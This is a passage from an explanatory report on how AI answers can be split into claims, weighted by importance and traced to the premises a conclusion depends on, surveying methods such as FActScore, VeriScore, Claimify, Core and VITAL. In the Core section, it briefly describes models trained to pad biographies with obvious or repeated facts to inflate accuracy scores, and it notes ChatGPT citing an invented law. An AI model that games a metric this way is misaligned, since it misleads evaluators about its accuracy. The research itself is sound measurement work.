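The wording may have changed since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that in August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle unsupported premises. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists new material in the October revision on context, users' own choices and social norms, but no requirement to mark claims. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with its predecessor and judges the two similar in philosophy and in practice.

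Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), dated January 21, 2026, relies more on character and judgment than on rules. It says Claude should be calibrated, acknowledge uncertainty when relevant, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also says Claude's reasoning should be faithful, meaning that the reasoning it shows should reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour. It includes no instruction to mark claims individually or to show which claims a conclusion depends on.

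It does, however, support both indirectly. Claude should consider what a conscientious professional would do in its position, which includes being honest about "your confidence in your conclusions", and should apply the standards of whatever role it takes on. When it helps a journalist, for example, it should check facts as an exemplary journalist would. By the same reasoning, Claude should name its linchpin assumptions when it writes an intelligence assessment. It is less clear whether Claude should do so when a user asks a question about a car.

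Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. Constantin reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Commercial pressure may also favour less marking. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it advertised fewer unnecessary caveats, which it said could interrupt the flow of conversation. A month earlier, it had said that GPT-5.2 Instant more reliably put the most important information first. Putting information first signals that it is important, but doesn't show whether the conclusion depends on it.

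### Questioning the author later

When a professional marks how well a claim is supported, a person or an institution is accountable for that mark. In 2025 the CIA published a review of the 2017 report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election. The review criticised the CIA and FBI for placing high confidence in the judgment that Russia wanted to help Trump. The agency could still examine its files and question people who had worked on the report. A superior can also ask an analyst which informant a claim came from, and an analyst who is often wrong with "high confidence" may lose readers' trust.

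Analysts can also build a record that others can score. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The analysts were good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and their main fault was too little confidence. Senior analysts did better than junior ones. This record gives readers a reason to take an analyst's "very likely" seriously.

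A user can ask an assistant why it was confident, but the reply is newly written text and may not describe how the model reached its answer. The reply may also come from a different model. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4, so a user who returned to question an earlier claim would have received a reply from one of the newer models.

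Developers can test a model on thousands of questions in a day, while an analyst needs years to make that many forecasts. But developers would have to repeat the tests for each new version, since a good record for GPT-5.1 doesn't guarantee that GPT-5.4's marks are equally reliable.

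## How is an answer split into claims that can be judged one by one?

Testing a model's marks or showing them to readers first requires dividing its answers into separate claims, which researchers call decomposition. A language model usually does this one sentence at a time, and a second program then checks each claim against web pages or reference documents.

### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a user asks how far the CUPRA Born can go on one charge, and the assistant writes, "It's a great car, and since it has a 60 kWh battery, it can go 328 km in cold weather." The sentence contains an error, because 328 km is Green NCAP's warm-weather result and the cold-weather result was 221 km. A typical method has four steps:

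1. Select what someone could check. "It's a great car" is an opinion, so the splitter drops it.
2. Add missing context, which researchers call decontextualization. "It" becomes "the CUPRA Born", so that a checker who sees only the claim knows which car it is about.
3. Split compound statements. This gives "The CUPRA Born has a 60 kWh battery" and "The CUPRA Born can go 328 km in cold weather".
4. Discard duplicates. If another sentence in the answer also gives the battery size, only one copy stays. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, convert each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treat two claims as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.92, where 1 is identical.

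Only the claim about the battery is true, so the sentence scores 1 out of 2, or 50%. A splitter that prefers smaller pieces would separate the distance from the weather:

- The CUPRA Born has a 60 kWh battery (true).
- The CUPRA Born can go 328 km (true, since it did so in warm weather).
- The range of 328 km applies in cold weather (false).

The score is now 2 out of 3, or 67%, although the assistant's sentence hasn't changed. Both splits are defensible, and there is no obvious place to stop splitting. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It divides naturally into one claim per state, but it could also be split further to extract "California exists".

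### From FActScore to VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made this way of scoring long answers popular. Their formula is:

FActScore of an answer = supported claims ÷ all claims

A model's score is the average over its answers, leaving out any questions it declines. Human annotators split biographies of 183 people, written by three models, into facts and checked each fact. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts each and scored 58% on average. The formula weights every fact equally, which Min and colleagues state as an assumption.

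SAFE, which followed in 2024, added steps to rewrite vague references and remove irrelevant claims, and it checked claims with Google Search. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE still extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and split one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only checkable claims about a single event or state, and keeps details such as time and place. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

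FActScore doesn't penalize answers for saying very little, so a biography containing only one claim scores 100% if that claim is correct. SAFE and VeriScore also reward answers for containing more supported claims. If S of an answer's N claims are supported, its precision is P = S ÷ N. Its recall is R = S ÷ K, capped at 1, where VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in models' answers to that type of question. The final score is 2PR ÷ (P + R).

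When K is 16, an answer with 10 claims, 8 of them supported, has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and a score of 0.62. If the assistant adds eight true remarks about charging stations, the score rises to 0.94, even if the conclusion depends on none of them.

### Claimify and its tests

Metropolitansky and Larson at Microsoft Research built Claimify, a splitter that discards a sentence if its meaning is unclear. A language model first removes anything that can't be checked, then looks for ambiguity. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" may or may not mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies. If the surrounding text says that A builds solar panels and B reduces farms' water use, most readers would settle on one reading, so the model rewrites the sentence to match. If readers would probably disagree, Claimify drops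 the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It dropped at most 5.4% of sentences for this reason with each of the three models tested.

Finally, the model splits the sentence and puts any context it inferred in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A reader can then see which words were not in the original.

The paper also proposes three tests for any splitter:

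- Entailment: if the original sentence is true, the claim must be true as well.
- Coverage: the claims should include everything checkable and leave out the rest. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a splitter should extract the numbers of stars and stripes but not "iconic".
- Decontextualization: adding the missing context should not reverse the result of a fact-check. If John Smith supports government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles, the bare claim "John Smith supports government regulations" may look false to a checker who finds that he opposes them in health care. The test therefore writes a second version of each claim with all the available context, searches for evidence on both versions and compares the verdicts.

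Metropolitansky and Larson used GPT-4o to run four splitters on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. One of them, DnD from *DnDScore* (2024), splits sentences and adds context in a single step.

| Splitter | Claims tested for entailment | Claims that follow from the source | Pieces of information correctly included or left out | Claims that pass the context test (Google Search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
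| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.9% | 80.6% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 64.7% | 78.3% |

VeriScore's claims were faithful but captured only 56% of the checkable information, compared with 88% for Claimify. DnD captured 92% but also included most of the uncheckable information.

The splitters differed much less on context. Even with Claimify, adding the missing context reversed the verdict on 11.5% of claims, so the marks on those claims would depend on how much context the splitter kept.

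GPT-4o split the answers into claims and did most of the judging, and all the answers came from one dataset. The researchers checked samples by hand and disagreed with the model on 5 of 80 entailment judgements.

### Keeping padding out of the score

An answer can pass all these tests and still consist mostly of trivial claims. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score for accuracy.

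Core is a filter between the splitter and the checker. It gives each claim a weight and picks the set with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. The weight is −log P, where P is the probability that the claim is true, given only bland facts such as "the subject is a person". "Biden is a human" has a P close to 1, so its weight is close to 0. A claim with a P of one in a thousand has a weight of 6.9. "Michael Collins was a pilot" follows from "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission", so Core can keep only one of them, and the more specific claim has the higher weight.

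To test the filter, the researchers trained one version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write biographies full of obvious facts and another to repeat itself.

| Biographies by Mistral 7B | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Full of obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Without the Core filter, anyone could raise a model's score by making its answers worse. Core also reduces the differences between splitters. When *DnDScore* applied it to the output of several splitters, each averaged 19 to 25 remaining claims per answer.

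Core gives more weight to claims that are harder to guess, regardless of how much the conclusion depends on them. Few people would guess that the CUPRA Born is named after a district of Barcelona, so that claim would get a high weight even in an answer about the car's range. A premise that everyone knows would get a low weight, even if the whole answer depended on it. Jiang and colleagues let users substitute other weights, but finding weights that reflect importance is a separate problem.

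### Training a model to split

Newer splitters learn from how useful their splits are, whereas those described so far follow written instructions. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains a model to decide how finely to split a text and rewards it based on the checker's confidence.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small Llama model to split sentences into claims by imitating a model about fifty times its size. They then trained it further by rewarding splits that led the checker to the right verdict and met a checklist, which included keeping all necessary qualifiers. Before it splits a sentence, the model lists relations such as cause, comparison and negation that the claims have to preserve.

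The comparison of the methods used six sets of texts. It measured verification performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising supported and unsupported texts.

| Splitting method | Average claims per text | Verification performance |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.8% |
| *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* | 1.7 | 65.9% |

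The number of claims varies more than thirteenfold between splitters, so a score means little unless the splitter is named. Methods that produced a moderate number of claims performed best. The method with the fewest claims recognised only 8% of the unsupported answers from Copilot, compared with 50% for the new model, probably because a search on a large claim is less likely to find evidence against one small part of it.

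When Magomere and colleagues rewarded their model only for its output format and the checker's result, it also learned to make fewer, larger claims. It then did worse on one unfamiliar dataset than the untrained model.

Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DecomposeRL*, trained a model to break a claim into questions and answer them from a document. They first asked an AI judge how relevant each question was, but it gave nearly all of them about 0.9, including tangential ones. They replaced this with a test in which the judge reaches a verdict on the claim with and without each answer:

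| Verdict with the answer | Verdict without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 |
| Right | Right | ½ |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 |

The set of questions gets the same reward as its worst question, so several good questions can't make up for a misleading one. Removing this test from training hardly affected accuracy on familiar kinds of claims but lowered it from 69.8% to 65.0% on unfamiliar ones.

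The test resembles the definition of a load-bearing claim, but it gives partial credit to redundant answers, so the eight reasons in CFAR's example would not all count as filler.

### What splitting can destroy

Splitting can separate a claim from its conditions. In the three-way split of the CUPRA sentence, "can go 328 km" counts as true only because "in cold weather" is now a separate claim. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026), which deals with customer conversations, notes that a phrase such as "after I move" can carry the business meaning of a statement. Similarly, according to *ConflictScore* (2026), a statement that includes its exceptions may count as properly qualified if kept whole but as several unsupported claims if split.

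A splitter can also hide a mistake in the answer by correcting it. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes how a model might fix a wrong date of birth while rewriting a sentence. The answer would then get credit for a fact it got wrong.

Splitting an answer often removes words such as "because" and "therefore" too. CREDENCE splits claims at adverbial clauses, which include most clauses beginning with "because" or "if". Both splits of the CUPRA sentence lost "since".

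This loss matters because the link between two true claims can be wrong. "Electric cars are popular, so the CUPRA Born can go 221 km in cold weather" consists of two true claims and would score 100%, but the first is no reason to believe the second.

Splitting also has an uncertain effect on the accuracy of fact-checking. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) notes that some studies report gains and others losses. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's performance but cost two to four times as much. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting made checks of numerical claims less accurate, mainly because some sub-questions concerned side issues and misled the model.

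The evidence the checker receives may explain part of the disagreement. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims improved macro-F1 by about 6 percentage points on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence, but made a negligible difference when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim.

Most of these studies test only whether a claim as a whole is true. A mark has to show which part of an answer is weak, so marking requires splitting the answer in some way, even if that doesn't make the overall verdict more accurate.

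### Larger claims and links to the original text

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps conditions attached to a claim by dividing a complex statement into a core and a set of qualifiers, which can record times, places, conditions and causes. In "the CUPRA Born can go 328 km in cold weather", the qualifier would be "in cold weather" and the rest would be the core. The checker can reject the qualifier and accept the core, and a reader sees the two together.

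TriQua's scores differed from human scores by about 8 percentage points on average for biographies written by ChatGPT, and VeriScore's differed by about 9. But the human scores came from counting small facts, which may favour a method that counts cores and qualifiers separately.

Some statements are better left whole because they would lose their point if split into small facts. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. *ConflictScore* suggests merging related statements from different parts of an answer into fuller claims. SmoothScore, the tool for finding overstated conclusions, leaves each conclusion whole. But a single mark on a long claim doesn't show which part is doubtful.

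An assistant can also keep the list of split claims hidden and put the marks on its original sentences, so that readers still see "since" and "in cold weather". The marks can still be wrong if the checker judged a claim without its condition.

Splitters seem to misstate individual claims fairly rarely. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. One claim misrepresented the original, and 13 were accurate but hard to understand on their own. The researchers also looked for missing claims, but not for missing links between claims.

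## Which claims matter most to the question that was asked?

A paragraph can contain more than 20 claims, and a user who asked for one fact needs only a few of them. Researchers usually find those few by having a person or a model judge how much each claim helps answer the question. They call a claim vital if the judge decides the answer needs it.

### Nuggets

The label "vital" comes from TREC, a series of evaluations in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares search and question-answering systems. Voorhees's 2003 paper *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes a pilot test with questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" For each question, human assessors listed "nuggets", facts that an answer either clearly contains or clearly doesn't. They then marked as vital the nuggets that a good answer had to contain.

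The list for Reeve had three vital nuggets (he was an actor, he had an accident, and he underwent treatment) and three others, including that he wrote an autobiography. One system's answer covered his acting, his accident and his campaigning on spinal cord injuries. Its recall was 2/3 because only vital nuggets counted. Mentioning the campaigning didn't raise recall, but it did no harm, since each matched nugget of either type allowed the answer another 100 characters before a length penalty began. Text that matched no nugget used up that allowance.

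Two assessors separately judged every answer. Their scores put the eight sets of answers in the same order, except for two sets with almost equal scores.

Later TREC evaluations labelled the other nuggets "okay". *Will pyramids built of nuggets topple over?* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2006) criticised the split between vital and okay nuggets for making the evaluation unstable. Systems essentially got credit only for vital nuggets, so the median score on many questions was zero. Lin and Demner-Fushman proposed combining several assessors' judgements, which makes importance a matter of degree. Dang and Lin found that this made the 2006 evaluation more stable with little extra work.

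Language models can now do the assessors' work. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write and label nuggets for TREC 2024, a job that took human assessors about two and a half hours per question. For a question about how African rulers contributed to the slave trade, GPT-4o labelled the exchange of slaves for firearms "vital" and the growth of slavery within Africa "okay". Overall, it labelled 66–70% of its nuggets "vital", compared with 59–61% on the lists that assessors wrote or edited for the same questions.

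The automatic scores ranked whole systems much as the human scores did. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.73 and 0.90. For answers to a single question, τ averaged only 0.36 to 0.54, and Pradeep and colleagues consider the method inadequate for finding faults in individual answers. A visible mark would have to be reliable for individual answers, because a user reads one answer at a time.

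### A wrong answer among correct details

Nuggets come from an answer key, so they show what an answer has left out. An evaluator has to rank the answer's claims by importance to find out whether the most important one is wrong. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces VITAL, a set of measures that covers both omissions and errors in the most important claims.

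GPT-4o splits an answer into claims and labels each one as vital, okay or less important. It is instructed to ignore whether a claim is true, so a false statement that directly answers the question still counts as vital. For a question about who wrote Whitney Houston's "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", it labelled the false claim "written by Diane Warren" as vital and the release date as less important. After labelling the claims, GPT-4o checks them against reference documents.

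Two of the measures are percentages:

- Vital precision = supported vital claims ÷ all vital claims in the answer
- Vital recall = vital nuggets found in the answer ÷ all vital nuggets for the question

The other two each score the answer as a whole. Response-level precision is 1 if any vital claim is unsupported, and response-level recall is 1 if any vital nugget is missing. Each is 0 otherwise, so a lower score is better, despite the names.

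To test the measures, Wanner and colleagues built VitalErrors from 6,733 questions in six existing datasets. GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph, then made one copy with the most important piece of information removed and another with that piece made false. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, it changed "Apache" to "Sioux" in the first sentence and left the rest alone.

The table shows the averages for the 3,000 questions that have a single correct answer.

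| Measure | Unaltered answers | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (all claims count equally) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Recall of all nuggets | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Vital recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers missing a vital nugget | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

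When the answer to the question is wrong, FActScore falls by only 6 points, while vital precision falls by 24. FActScore falls less because an average paragraph had 22 claims and only about 4 were vital. The wrong answers scored around 60% on their opening claims alone, but the accurate background that followed raised the score.

Neither kind of precision detects a missing key fact, since leaving something out doesn't make the remaining claims false. When the songwriters were removed from the Whitney Houston answer, GPT-4o labeled none of the remaining claims vital and raised the release date from "less important" to "okay", although the question hadn't changed. The labels therefore depend partly on what else is in the answer, and an assistant that marked its most relevant claims could draw attention to background in an answer that never addresses the question.

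The recall measures respond to omissions, and may do so better than the comparison shows. The instructions given to GPT-4o for removing the key fact included an example answer about whether air or water vapour is denser. The altered version omits the opening sentence, "Air is denser than water vapor", but still ends by saying that water vapour is less dense. If GPT-4o followed this example closely, some answers in the "missing" column still contained the key fact.

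### What the false alarms would mean for a mark

The test catches 89.5% of wrong answers but also flags 45% of the unaltered ones, so most of the warnings it triggers could be false. Suppose an assistant shows a warning whenever the test finds an unsupported vital claim, and 100 of its 1,000 answers have the key fact wrong. The warning would appear on about 90 of the wrong answers and 405 of the others. Only 18% of the warnings would be justified, and users who check a few and find nothing wrong would probably start to ignore them. The absence of a warning would be more informative, because only about 2% of the answers without one would be wrong.

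The real false-alarm rate is probably lower than 45%, because GPT-4o must have got some of the unaltered answers wrong, and flagging those is correct. Other answers may have been right but lacked evidence in the reference documents. Wanner and colleagues did not report how many flags fell into each group.

Part of the problem is that one rejected claim is enough to flag the whole answer. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 19% of correct answers that have 4 vital claims and 43% of those that have 11.

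Marking only the rejected claim would at least show the reader where to look, but it would still produce many marks, since on average 27% of the vital claims in an unaltered answer were unsupported. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model would probably reject fewer true claims, but it might not be better at choosing which claims to call vital.

### Other ways to measure importance

Another way to judge how much a fact matters is to count how many strong models mention it. *MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers to a question about China's largest ethnic minority. One correctly names the Zhuang but puts their population at more than 18 million instead of more than 19 million. The other names the Han, who are the majority. Each answer has one error in four claims, so both score 75% if every claim counts equally.

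Ning and colleagues have GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus answer the same question. A fact gets a weight of 4 if all three mention it, 3 if two do and 2 if only one does. Weighted precision is the total weight of the supported claims divided by the total weight of all claims. If naming the minority has a weight of 4 and each other claim has a weight of 2, the answer that names the Zhuang scores 8 ÷ 10, or 80%, and the one that names the Han scores 6 ÷ 10, or 60%.

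This calculation assumes that the program matches the false claim about the Han to the true claim it replaced. Strong models would rarely call the Han a minority, so a simple count would find no mentions of the most damaging claim. Counting mentions also gives more weight to what models habitually say. All three might say that electric cars are increasingly popular, while none mentions how much energy a particular car uses at freezing point.

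Two people rated answers to 50 questions, and their ratings correlated with a score based on these weights (r = 0.70, p = 0.036). These values fit a sample of nine, the number of models compared, so the correlation was probably calculated across models rather than individual answers. This suggests that the score ranks models roughly as people do, but not that it picks out the right claims within an answer.

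Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, ask a model to rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance and again for salience. Relevance is how directly the fact helps to answer the question, and salience is how central it is to the topic. They convert both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and add them, usually with equal weight:

importance = (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + (salience − 1) ÷ 4

Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts an answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list. If three facts have importance 2, 1.5 and 0.5, an answer that omits only the last one scores 3.5 ÷ 4, or 88%. It would score 67% if all three facts counted equally.

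Jafari and colleagues found that models cover the few most important facts better than the full set. However, their salience rating is close to their relevance rating, because the instructions to the model define salience as how important a sentence is "for answering the query", compared with the other sentences. The paper also doesn't report how well the ratings match people's.

Fact-checkers use a different criterion, check-worthiness, which is whether a claim needs verifying against an outside source, as "cows drink water" does not. In *WILDCLAIMS*, Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) applied this criterion to 3,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Only about a third of the users' messages were requests for information, but check-worthy claims also appeared in other tasks. For example, when a user asked for a fake lawsuit set in Ontario, ChatGPT wrote one citing a "Torture Act" that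 doesn't exist.

The researchers extracted 121,905 claims by two methods and labelled 100 from each by hand. They judged 40% of one sample and 64% of the other check-worthy. From this they estimated that at least 18% to 51% of conversations contain a check-worthy claim, cautiously assuming that no conversation contains more than one claim. Estimates from automatic classifiers were as high as 76%.

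People agreed moderately well on which claims to check. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67 for one sample and 0.58 for the other. Classifiers disagreed much more than people did, with one labelling 91% of the larger set of claims check-worthy and another 51%. An assistant that marked every claim labelled check-worthy would show an average of 28 marks per conversation with the first classifier and 16 with the second.

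Check-worthiness is also a poor guide to whether a claim matters to the question. The half-hour charging time in the electric car answer is worth checking, but it doesn't matter to the question because the trip involves no charging. The invented Ontario law matters if the user is learning to write a lawsuit, but hardly at all if the document is a joke.

### When there is no single answer

The VITAL measures work much less well on the 3,733 open-ended questions in VitalErrors, such as requests for a biography. GPT-4o labelled 11 of the 29 claims in an average unaltered answer as vital. When it falsified the claim it judged most important, vital precision fell from 82.7% to 75.4%, only slightly more than FActScore's fall from 83.6% to 78.8%. The response-level test flagged 74% of the wrong answers but also 53% of the unaltered ones. The test for missing nuggets was almost useless because it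 flagged 87% of unaltered answers and 91% of those with the key fact removed.

Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation, achievements or birthplace matters most in a biography. The labeller therefore marks many claims as vital, and each one could cause a false alarm. The nuggets also depend on which documents the model read. An accurate, sensible answer about F. Scott Fitzgerald can still omit several facts that are prominent in those documents.

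Stronger models won't fully solve the problem of ranking claims by importance, because importance depends on the reader's purpose, and a request for a biography rarely states one. An assistant could still mark how well each claim is supported.

### The legal test of a consequential claim

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose checking the "consequential" claims in legal answers. A claim is consequential if whether it is true would plausibly affect, for example, the user's legal action, deadline, rights or need for a lawyer. In a tool for the public, a claim qualifies if a reasonable layperson might act differently because of it, while in a tool for lawyers it qualifies if it would need a legal source in a memo or brief.

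The proposal includes rules for borderline cases:

| Type of statement | Consequential if it | Usually not consequential if it |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline or filing step | states a date, a required form or the right court | says only that deadlines vary and the user should check local rules |
| Eligibility or right | states who qualifies for a benefit or protection | describes the benefit without applying it to the user |
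| Description of a source | presents the source as binding or current | names the source only as further reading |
| Definition or background | supports advice or a legal conclusion | explains a word without recommending anything |

The proposed error score weights claims by risk. A general background statement is low risk, a claim that may affect how someone prepares documents is medium risk, and a claim about a deadline, child custody or immigration status is high risk. The score is the total weight of the unsupported claims divided by the total weight of all the consequential claims.

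Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the scheme on 18 short answers they wrote themselves. This shows that someone can apply the labels, but not that independent lawyers would apply them the same way or that a model could apply them at all.

The test is closer than relevance to the definition of a load-bearing claim because it is based on what would happen if the claim were false. But it covers the effect on the user's action, not on the answer's conclusion. For example, "You may qualify for free legal help" could change what a user does next even if the answer's conclusion about a deadline doesn't depend on it.

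### Why relevance is not dependence

One of the questions in that trial came from a user who had lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asked whether there were 30 days to appeal. The standard answer is yes, and it can cite a real rule that sets a 30-day limit. But the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A user who read the standard answer on day 40 might give up an appeal that was still open.

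The answer depends on the department being a federal agency. If the user had lost to a private company, the correct deadline would have been 30 days. But the sentence about the department looks like background, and GPT-4o put a sentence of the same form, "Boy Meets Girl is a pop group", among the least important claims in the Whitney Houston answer. Under the legal test, the sentence about the department would be consequential because it supports a conclusion about a deadline.

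The VITAL labels are likely to miss such premises because GPT-4o's instructions reserve "vital" for claims that directly address the question, and describe supporting claims as useful but "non-essential". In the answer about air and water vapour, the vital claim would be "Air is denser than water vapor". The claim that water vapour has a molecular weight of 18 would only be "okay", even though water vapour would be the denser gas if the figure were 38. Jafari and colleagues' scale can rate premises more highly, since it gives the top relevance rating to a fact that either directly answers the question or is "crucial to the answer".

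In the electric car answer, "yes, the car can cover 270 km" would be vital and "the car uses 20 kWh per 100 km" would probably be okay. Marking the vital claim would direct the driver to the sentence that answers the question, which is easy to find without help, rather than to the figure that needs checking.

Labelling premises as vital too would still miss any that the answer leaves out. The standard reply about the appeal omits the premise that no federal agency is involved, so there is no claim to label. A checker would have to start from the conclusion and look for unstated premises, as analysts do in a key assumptions check.

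## Which claims does the conclusion rest on?

Working backwards from a conclusion to its premises produces a dependency graph, a diagram of claims in which arrows run from premises to what the answer concludes from them. The graph for the electric car answer has two steps:

- "The battery holds 60 kWh" + "The car uses 20 kWh per 100 km" → "The range is 300 km"
- "The range is 300 km" + "The trip is 270 km" → "Yes, the car can make the trip"

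The remarks about popularity and fast charging are filler, so no arrow leads from them to the "yes". The arrows also don't follow the order of the text, where the "yes" came before the reasons. *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (Park, 2026) gives the example of a calculation in an appendix that supports a theorem in the main text.

### Joint and alternative premises

The battery and consumption figures are joint premises, because calculating the range requires both. Suppose the assistant had instead relied on two reports of someone driving the same route in the same model last January without charging, one from a colleague of the user and one from a motoring magazine. These would be alternative premises, because either would be enough. Philosophers call joint premises "linked" and alternative premises "convergent".

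In a graph with plain arrows, two arrows pointing to one conclusion look the same whether the conclusion needs both premises or only one. Park solves this by grouping the arrows. Any one group is enough to support the conclusion, but only if every premise in that group holds.

The difference matters when the premises are uncertain. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure of the battery figure, 80% sure of the consumption figure and 99% sure of the unstated premise that the car sets off fully charged. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.75, lower than the 0.80 for the weakest premise alone. Confirming the consumption figure would raise the chance to 0.94, while confirming the battery figure would raise it only to 0.79.

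Alternative premises have the opposite effect. If each report is 80% likely to be right, the chance that both are wrong is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, so the chance that at least one is right is 0.96. This holds only if the reports are independent. If the magazine repeated the colleague's story, both reports would be right or wrong together, and the chance would stay at 0.80. Independence matters much less for the three joint premises, whose combined probability is between 0.74 and 0.80 however they are connected.

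These figures show how likely the argument is to work. The answer "yes" could be true even if the argument fails, for example because the car uses only 18 kWh per 100 km.

An argument can also fail when all its stated premises are true. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the argument "The lawn is wet. Therefore, it rained." Someone who replies that the lawn is dry disputes the premise, while someone who replies that the sprinkler ran overnight accepts the premise but disputes the inference, because the sprinkler explains the wet lawn without rain.

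In the car example, citing Green NCAP's cold-weather test attacks a premise, the consumption figure. If the battery is only 80% full, both of the assistant's figures are still right but the car will stop after 240 km, so pointing this out attacks the inference. An assistant that marked only its stated claims could correctly show both figures as well supported, and the driver could still run out of charge.

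### The deletion and negation tests

Two tests show whether a conclusion depends on a claim. In the deletion test, you remove the claim and check whether the conclusion still follows from the others. In the negation test, you suppose the claim is false and check whether the conclusion changes.

| Claim | Deletion test | Negation test |
|---|---|---|
| The battery holds 60 kWh | "Yes" no longer follows | "Yes" becomes "no" below 54 kWh |
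| The car uses 20 kWh per 100 km | "Yes" no longer follows | "Yes" becomes "no" above 22.2 kWh |
| The range is 300 km | "Yes" still follows, because a reader can recalculate the range | "Yes" becomes "no" below 270 km |
| Electric cars are increasingly popular | "Yes" still follows | No change |
| The car sets off fully charged (unstated) | There is nothing to delete | "Yes" becomes "no" below a 90% charge |

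The negation test requires choosing a specific false claim, because "not 20 kWh" could mean 19 or 27. The deletion test avoids that choice but misses assumptions the answer doesn't state.

Both tests have forerunners in philosophy. *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) describes five tests that the philosopher Douglas Walton listed in 1996 for telling joint premises from alternative ones. Some treat a premise as false, while others "suspend" it, meaning they treat it as not known to be either true or false.

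The two treatments can give different results. If the assistant didn't know about the colleague's trip, the magazine's report would still support the "yes". But if the colleague had run out of charge on the route, the magazine's report would look doubtful too.

### Testing sets of claims

Suppose the driver will set out if the chance of arriving is at least 75%. The two reports together put that chance at 96%, and deleting either one leaves it at 80%, so the answer is still "yes". A program that deletes one claim at a time would therefore mark both reports as unnecessary. If the assistant then cut both, nothing would support its answer. If the driver required at least 90%, the same test would mark both reports as necessary.

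Testing sets of claims solves this problem. Deleting both reports removes all support for the "yes", so the answer depends on the pair even though it doesn't depend on either report alone. In CFAR's example, there are eight reasons and any five are enough. A program would test deleting 8 single reasons, 28 pairs and 56 triples without any effect before finding that deleting any four breaks the argument.

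The number of sets grows very quickly, because n claims form 2ⁿ − 1 sets. A paragraph with 22 claims, the average in the study by Wanner and colleagues, has 231 pairs and more than 4 million sets in total.

Shapley values, from game theory, summarise all these sets in one score per claim. A claim's score is its average contribution when the claims are added one at a time, in every possible order. Whichever report comes first adds 0.80 and the other adds 0.16, so each gets a score of 0.48.

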